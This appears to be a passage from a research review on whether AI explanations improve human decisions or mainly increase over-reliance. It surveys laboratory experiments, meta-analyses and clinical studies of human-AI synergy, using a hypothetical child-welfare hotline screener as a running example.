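People may not bother to check even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and each correct answer earns 50 cents. A perfect check changes the answer in 20% of cases, so it is worth at most 10 cents on average. If a correct answer earns one cent, the check is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and few people would do a long check for that. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking a 50-cent answer is worth at most half a cent on average.

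On this model, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, but do little when checking the explanation takes as long as solving the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route it showed went through a wall.

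Drawing the route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected a reduction at 25 by 25. In mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy rose. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, people could give up part of their pay for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 credits in 100 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

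These results are good evidence that over-reliance responds to effort and reward, at least when people can check the answer conclusively. They always could in the mazes, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A screener may have far stronger reasons to check than someone earning 50 cents, but even careful checking of five risk factors can't conclusively show whether the AI is right.

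### Reasons that persuade without informing

The rival account is that fluent reasons make an answer more believable whether or not it is right. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, using common-sense questions, where people hardly need help. People rated how plausible an answer was from 1 to 5 alongside arguments for or against it. The arguments were written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and contained no new evidence. Compared with ratings from other people who saw no arguments, an argument for a wrong answer raised its average rating by almost half a point, and an argument against a right answer lowered its rating by more than a point.

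In one exception, arguments for right answers slightly lowered those answers' ratings, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for the obvious, people start to wonder whether it is so obvious. Arguments can evidently have the opposite of their intended effect, and here too they moved people away from the truth.

### What each account predicts

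The two accounts give different results when applied to the invented hotline figures. Suppose that a persuasive explanation gets half of the screeners who would have rejected the advice to accept it, whether the advice is right or wrong. Suppose that a checkable explanation instead prevents half of the errors of each kind.

| | Advice only | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
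| Right advice followed (of 850) | 760 | 805 | 805 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 150) | 110 | 130 | 55 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 800 | 825 | 900 |

An explanation can raise accuracy by persuading people to follow the AI or by helping them check its advice. Both have the same effect when the AI is right, and differ only when it is wrong: persuasion increases over-reliance, while checking reduces it. A rise in overall accuracy, or in agreement with the AI, therefore doesn't show whether an explanation persuaded people or helped them check.

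Persuasion that works equally well on right and wrong advice removes the same share of good and bad overrides, so it moves the pair's accuracy towards the AI's 850 but never past it. If the pair was already more accurate than the AI, as the endoscopists were with colorectal lesions, persuasion would make it less accurate. Checking can take the pair past the AI's accuracy, and in this example it takes the pair to 900.

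The accounts also disagree about which explanations should matter. If people use explanations to check predictions, an explanation that doesn't help them check should leave the first column unchanged, and a random heatmap should have no effect. If people respond to fluency, better writing should increase reliance even when the prediction stays the same. Early tests of prose rationales favour the persuasion account. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that these rationales made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often and left accuracy about the same. But both accounts can be true of the same screen. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that fact-checkers relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw only its search results and quoted evidence, and over-relied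 on it when they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence.

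## Laboratory experiments on explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight experimental results that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In every one, the AI would have done better without the person. In one such experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Such gains could have come just from persuading people to follow a more accurate AI.

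### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which the AI and the people were about equally accurate. The 1,626 online workers either judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers picked items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to what people had scored alone in pilot tests. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

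On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence score they reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, they reached 88%. People working with the AI also did better than either alone on the other two tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three.

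The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes about books. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they may have come to trust the AI less. About 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the logic questions.

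The researchers also presented the case for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. People can know that the AI may be wrong without knowing the right answer. Explanations written by a person didn't help either, although 70% of the beer group who saw them found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

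### Making people think first

These results may occur because people barely examine explanations and take them as a sign that the AI is competent. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a remedy based on "cognitive forcing", an idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's quick first impression.

In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

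| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking clearly reduced over-reliance. But on the meals the AI got wrong, people who had to think first still did far worse than people with no AI. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly either. Accuracy on the meals the AI got right appears, from the averages, to have fallen from about 72% to about 67%, which cancelled most of the gain on the meals it got wrong. People seem to have become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

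Participants also rated the forced-thinking designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower too, but those differences could be due to chance. Forced thinking helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got both ingredients right 11% of the time with forced thinking and 2% without it. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, not a significant difference.

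Later tests of forced reflection have had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people to choose meals for someone with diabetes. Accuracy did not detectably improve when the AI asked them questions to prompt reflection, or when they had to enter their own confidence. But only 18 people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

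People in the study by Chen and colleagues had trouble telling good AI advice from bad, and gave up right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people had been right at first in 203 cases, and they ended up wrong in 94 of these (46%). When the AI was right, people had been wrong at first in 481 cases, and they corrected their answer in 200 of these (42%).

### How to read an experiment on explanations

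The measured effect of an explanation depends on what researchers compare it with. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 university students visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and one panel is missing. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Four other groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. They solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. If the researchers had compared explanations only with no AI, explanations would have appeared to more than double accuracy, even though the AI's answer by itself produced nearly all of that gain.

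The results also need to be split by whether the AI was right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5 points, which could have been due to chance. People adopted 77% of the correct suggestions, but also 61% of the incorrect ones.

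The table shows three experiments from 2026, with both rules applied. Each experiment compared people who saw only the AI's answer with people who also saw an explanation. The figures are the share of final decisions that were correct.

| | AI right: answer only | AI right: with explanation | AI wrong: answer only | AI wrong: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 65% | 62% | 34% | 34% |
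| Used-car prices | 70% | 75% | 40% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 63% | 89% | 28% | 48% |

Explanations had almost no effect on the puzzles. On the car prices, they helped when the AI was right and hurt slightly when it was wrong, so they seem to have worked more by persuading people to agree with the AI. On the logic questions, they helped in both cases, which suggests that people used them to check the AI's answers.

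### More confident but no more accurate

The puzzle figures in the table come from another study by Cohen and colleagues, in which 27 master's students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. Because each student answered at all three stages, the researchers could separate the effect of the answer from that of the explanation.

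The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 before any advice and 3.61 after the answer, and rose only after the explanation, to 3.81. Measuring only confidence would therefore have made the explanations look successful. The study had too few students to rule out a modest effect on accuracy, but there was no sign that explanations helped when the AI was wrong.

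The car-price experiment was larger and found a benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, gave advice based on the photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose listings on which it was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw its written reasons.

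People who saw the reasons decided correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 62% for those who did not. After adjusting for differences among people and among cars, Mishra and colleagues estimate that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect to 33%. The gain is small, but the researchers had registered their prediction of it in advance.

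The gain came from participants following correct advice more often. They caught slightly fewer of the AI's errors, though that drop could be due to chance, and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect. Participants still scored well below the AI's 75%. They overrode it in 30.5% of decisions, and fewer than a third of those overrides were correct.

### Two opinions from the same model

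Mishra and colleagues also tested whether showing the advice in parts helps. Some participants saw the overall verdict plus separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. It seems reasonable to expect people to check the advice less closely when the two separate verdicts agree and more closely when they conflict.

People deferred to the AI more when the verdicts agreed. They followed correct advice 80% of the time, up from 71% when they saw only the overall verdict, but they corrected only 25% of the AI's errors, down from 37.5%. Showing the verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted.

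In this experiment, the researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was correct 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed, so agreement did not predict whether the AI was right. Both partial verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants may have taken them for independent opinions, like the doctor in Amin and colleagues' theory who counts shared evidence twice. But the experiment can't show that people would ignore a conflict that did predict errors, especially if they had time to learn this from feedback.

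### Persuasive wording, trust and responsibility

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should have a stronger effect. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 online participants, who predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o supplied the AI predictions and wrote explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations appeared one word at a time so that participants would read them.

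The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanation styles, and none of them improved it over showing the prediction alone. Only the neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI, and the extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. About 30% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% of those who saw persuasive ones, though this difference may be due to chance.

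Stronger rhetoric didn't bring more agreement, so a simple version of the persuasion account fails. Perhaps a plain explanation already gives people all the reassurance they want, while an exaggerated one sounds like a sales pitch.

Explanations might also make people feel less responsible for the decision. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) explored this idea in *Unveiling the hidden layer* by asking 200 online participants whether 12 used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half of the participants saw how each feature of the car had affected the AI's answer. The original model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its inputs until it was right only half the time. On average, each participant gave up about one right answer to follow wrong advice, and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers by following right advice.

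People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with abandoning more correct answers. Among people who considered the AI equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer correct answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations both help and harm.

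The evidence for this chain of causes is weak. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but only measured trust and responsibility, using a questionnaire after the task. Someone who had followed the AI for 12 cars might well call it competent as a result. The correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning right answers was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. The study is a good reason to test whether explanations shift responsibility, but it doesn't establish that they do.

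### Logic questions, where explanations helped most

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from a third study by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. Students who saw only the AI's answers were correct 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw its written explanations were correct 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone. No group worked unaided, so the study can't strictly demonstrate synergy, but people had rarely beaten the AI by so much in earlier experiments.

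The students with explanations followed more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice. This may be because a reader can compare a written argument with the text of the question and notice a step that doesn't follow. That would fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can check them. It would also fit a finding by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026), that showing sources helps people reject a language model's wrong answers. Describing a visual pattern in words is less useful, because the reader has to translate the words back into shapes.

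This can't be the only reason, because short explanations written by experts brought accuracy to only 55.5%. Cohen and colleagues took these explanations from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where written arguments for the AI's answers to logic questions hadn't helped either. The newer explanations may have been more detailed or just better. The visual and logic studies also used different models and questions, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

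The result also rests on few people and few questions. Twenty students saw ChatGPT's explanations, and each met four wrong answers. They corrected 38 of the 80 errors, compared with 22 of 80 for the students who saw only the answer. The paper gives the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake. Another team should repeat the study with many more questions before anyone designs a system around it. Even so, the result is a clear counterexample to the claim that explanations never help people catch errors.

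### Online workers and short sessions

Most of these participants were online workers or students judging things they had no special knowledge of. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to experts making high-stakes decisions, such as doctors. Laboratory tasks also put all the relevant facts on the screen, so participants, unlike a hotline screener, have no information of their own to correct the AI with.

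Low pay is a weaker objection to these experiments than it may seem. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger bonuses reduced over-reliance in mazes, where people could check every answer. But in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points whether the stakes were low or high. Extra money may not help people who have no good way to check the advice. Online experiments also can't reproduce the fear of leaving a child in danger, and money is a poor substitute for it.

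Because the sessions are short, the AI must make frequent errors to give researchers enough to study. In these experiments it was wrong between 16% and 50% of the time. At that rate, participants soon discover that they must stay alert. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) describes a harder situation, in which a system screens heart patients reliably for months and then suddenly starts to miss murmurs. A 20-minute experiment can't show whether a doctor would notice the change.

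Feedback in these experiments also differs from feedback in real work. Bansal et al. and Marusich et al. told participants after every decision whether they had been right, so participants could learn when to doubt the AI. Mishra et al. and Matschak et al. gave no feedback. Caseworkers usually learn how some cases turned out, often much later, and never learn about others.

Most experiments also allow only one exchange, in which the AI gives an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. People can now question a chatbot about its advice and ask it to consider objections. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), such conversations can help people rely on AI more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but can also lead them to over-rely on it when it is wrong.

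Many of these experiments are too small to detect modest effects. Even with 240 people, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only average differences of about 3.7 points or more. An explanation that corrected three more decisions in every hundred would matter to an agency handling thousands of cases, but most experiments of this size would miss it.

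## Meta-analyses of the experiments

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so it can detect effects that the individual experiments are too small to show. For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of a system.

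The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Augmentation without synergy

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = -0.23, -0.39 to -0.07). On the ten-point test, they would score about six points higher than people alone and about two points lower than the better partner alone. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when journals prefer to publish successes. The researchers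 found no such pattern in the comparison with the better partner.

The table shows average synergy in different groups of experiments. A positive figure means that the pair beat the better partner.

| Group | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 |
| AI better alone | 249 | -0.54 |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | -0.25 |
| No explanation | 228 | -0.21 |
| AI gave a confidence score | 101 | -0.12 |
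| No confidence score | 269 | -0.29 |
| Choosing an option or a number | 336 | -0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | 34 | 0.19 |

Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. The type of task made a significant difference, although the average effect for creative tasks is based on few results and could be zero. Whether the human or the AI was better alone made by far the largest difference.

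An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, shows the same split. Participants from the same online pool used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

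The two tasks offered about the same room for synergy. If the person's and the AI's errors had been independent, at least one partner would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, which is 14 or 15 points above the better partner alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the condition that a person who is less accurate than the AI improves on its accuracy only if most of their overrides are right.

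However, part of the split comes from the choice of benchmark. The AI raised accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by nine on the birds, but only the bird result counts as synergy. Any net benefit from the advice is synergy when the person is the better partner, but when the AI is better, the person must first make up the whole gap between them. In the pooled results, too, people gained more from the AI when it was better than they were (0.74) than when it was worse (0.40).

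### Explanations compared with the prediction alone

The table's two rows on explanations are weak evidence, because experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. A better test compares people who saw an explanation with people in the same experiment who saw only the AI's prediction. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt at this comparison, with only nine papers. People who saw explanations did better than those who saw only the prediction by 0.07, with an interval from -0.15 to 0.30. They did better than people with no AI by 0.59, but that figure includes the benefit of the prediction itself.

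Haag (2026) analyzed 27 papers in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People with explained AI outperformed people with no help by 0.52. In the comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation, with 7,706 participants, the benefit was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), or slightly less than one point on the ten-point test.

Even this may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded after assignment, and selective reporting. Explanations added 0.05 in the studies at low risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, but without them the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The interval for the low-risk studies ran from -0.04 to 0.14, which is consistent with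 no benefit or with a gain of up to about a point and a half on the ten-point test.

There is some sign, mostly from five of the 68 comparisons, that the small average conceals large benefits in some experiments and large harms in others. When Haag removed those five, the average stayed at about 0.10 and the remaining results varied little more than they would by chance. Most of the explanations tested therefore seem to have had little effect on accuracy in either direction.

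The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for highlighting important features, 0.07 for showing similar cases and -0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change about a case for the AI to change its answer. Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the kind of explanation, but could not test this with the pooled data.

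Reviews that count successful studies can make explanations look more effective than pooled results do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies and that clinicians' trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. Such a count ignores the size of each effect and can credit explanations with gains that came from the AI's prediction. In one of the successful studies, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but the explanations may have contributed little of the gain. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies, also without pooling them, and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not make decisions more accurate.

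### Outcome feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the averages are discouraging partly because participants can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis gave outcome feedback, which tells participants the right answer as they go along. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 judgements, with no practice and no feedback.

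The table shows their estimates of average synergy, with 95% intervals.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | -0.17 (-0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (-0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments with explanations | -0.31 (-0.48 to -0.11) | 0.30 (-0.18 to 0.48) |

The bottom row suggests that explanations help when people get feedback and hurt when they don't. One plausible reason is that a doctor who learns the diagnosis after every scan might notice that the AI is usually wrong when its heatmap highlights the edge of the image. Without feedback, the same heatmap may only make the AI look competent.

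But none of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The estimates compare different experiments, and those with feedback may have had higher synergy for other reasons. Only four of the ten papers with feedback tested explanations, and they supplied 24 effect sizes. One of the four was the study by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations added nothing despite the feedback. The AI in that study was about as accurate as the participants, so synergy had a good chance of occurring with or without feedback.

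Berger and colleagues checked for rival causes by adding each characteristic from the original meta-analysis to their model in turn, including which partner was better alone. The direction of the results held. This makes a single obvious confounder less likely, but it can't rule out several acting together. Recording which partner was better also doesn't capture how close the two were. The researchers call the reanalysis "by no means definitive". To settle the question, someone would have to assign feedback at random among people who see the same AI and explanations.

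They also looked at three datasets that recorded every judgement in order. Participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. But learning to follow a better AI can't by itself produce synergy.

Feedback would be harder to provide in casework than in an experiment. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning, and almost all the feedback a hotline screener gets is of that kind. An agency could perhaps let staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, but most of those would be cases that someone had investigated.

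### What the averages leave out

The results behind the 2024 averages varied widely. For synergy, I² was 97.7%, meaning that chance in sampling participants explained only 2.3% of the variation between results. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss (-0.23). Of 315 effect sizes for decision accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive. An agency therefore can't use the average to predict whether its own staff would improve on its own algorithm.

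The averages also cannot show how a pair succeeded or failed. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that comparing mean performance with and without AI cannot explain why synergy arises. An explanation would require the person's first judgement on each case, and only 114 of the 370 effect sizes came from human-first designs.

All 370 also came from artificial settings, either in a laboratory or online, according to Berger and colleagues. Some participants were doctors or other experts, but average synergy was -0.23 for both experts and non-experts. In 65 cases, the researchers made up the advice instead of using a working AI. The pooled experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who handle the same kind of case for years, under supervision and with real consequences.

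The AI systems were also old. The search ended in June 2023, and most of the experiments used models that classify or predict rather than generate text. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since presented a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation averaged 0.53 and synergy -0.35, so the disappointing pattern also appears with generative AI.

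The estimate of synergy is based on only 171 of those effect sizes, because most researchers still do not test the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, it shrinks to -0.20 but remains a clear loss. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably misses the newest models. The agents could also make mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, and an auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers.

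In this newer set, augmentation was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This need not contradict Haag's finding that explanations add almost nothing, because the benchmark here is the person with no AI, and the comparison is again between different experiments. Systems that give explanations may also give better advice. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, partly because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests.

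### Relative skill as AI improves

If the relative-skill result holds, better AI will help people more but produce synergy less often. When the AI was the better partner in the 2024 data, people gained 0.74 from working with it but still fell 0.54 short of the AI alone, so they closed roughly three-fifths of the gap. Suppose a screener who is right 70% of the time alone always closed three-fifths of the gap. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the screener would reach 76%. With one that is right 95% of the time, the screener would reach 85%. The better AI would help the screener more, but leaving the final decision to the screener would then lower accuracy by ten points instead of four, compared with using the AI alone.

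However, the share may not stay constant. The pooled comparison compares different tasks rather than following one group of people as their AI improves. People may defer more to an AI that is plainly better than they are, especially if they get feedback. The loss would then shrink towards zero, but involving a person would still take time and money and add little benefit.

Average synergy rose from -0.56 in papers published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. AI was improving quickly over that period, but Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments that bring out synergy. The newer analysis's figure of -0.35 gives no sign that the rise continued, though it is not strictly comparable with the 2023 figure because generative AI does different tasks.

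Relative skill also depends on the person. An AI that is more accurate than online workers may be less accurate than a specialist, or than a caseworker who has met the family. An agency can find out which partner is better only by testing its own staff and its own algorithm on its own cases. Even if the algorithm is more accurate on average, average accuracy may be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people can be worth keeping in the process if they prevent rare but very damaging errors, and a person who did so could still lower average accuracy.

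## Experiments with doctors, reviewers and hiring and lending staff

Professionals may use explanations differently from online workers, because they can compare an explanation with what they already know. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on the public and on doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

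### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. An image classifier gave its answer and a confidence score for each photograph. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see only this output or to see it with a heatmap, similar photographs or a written explanation. They picked the photographs so that the classifier was right on 10 of each person's 12.

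The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed once they saw the AI's output.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | -14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | -15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | -17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | -21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published version by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same two figures, rounded to 13 and 21. The four overall gains did not differ significantly from one another, but the extra harm from written explanations when the advice was wrong was significant.

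The gains outweighed the losses because the classifier was right 83.3% of the time. If people reacted the same way to a worse classifier, written explanations would help less than the prediction alone once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 58%. Even with the better classifier, people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the classifier's own. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, although missing a melanoma is the more dangerous mistake.

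In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written explanation gave the plausible reason that one half did not match the other. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the explanations after the classifier had made its predictions, so it justified them whether or not they were correct. Much better models have since replaced it and may describe skin more accurately, but they are at least as fluent, and a more accurate description of an irregular mole could still support the wrong diagnosis.

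The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw photographs of 34 possible skin conditions and typed in as many as three diagnoses for each photograph. Unaided, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient to the AI's errors.

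The evidence for the doctors' resilience to wrong advice is weaker than it appears. Doctors who are right only about one time in nine can't become much less accurate. A doctor can also follow bad advice without losing accuracy, by replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong one. The lay people had only two options, so whenever they switched to the AI's wrong answer, they gave up a correct one.

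The doctors also made poor use of the AI's correct answers. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but doctors who had seen its answer put the right diagnosis first in only about 33%, and included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%. Their first diagnosis was therefore wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI was right.

Explanations did not detectably improve the doctors' accuracy beyond what the prediction alone achieved. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the interval for the difference ran from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of four. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. Their average accuracy was highest in that condition, but the study was too small to show that written explanations made doctors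 less accurate. With written explanations, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient to a specialist.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

An experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 seems to contradict this result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

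| | AI's (first) diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better (interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

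The table only weakly supports that mechanism. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and the diagnoses were right more often. Step-by-step reasoning kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy. But it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. On those cases, the radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with the short answer and 96% with the list. There was less room for improvement, since the unaided group got 78% of these cases right.

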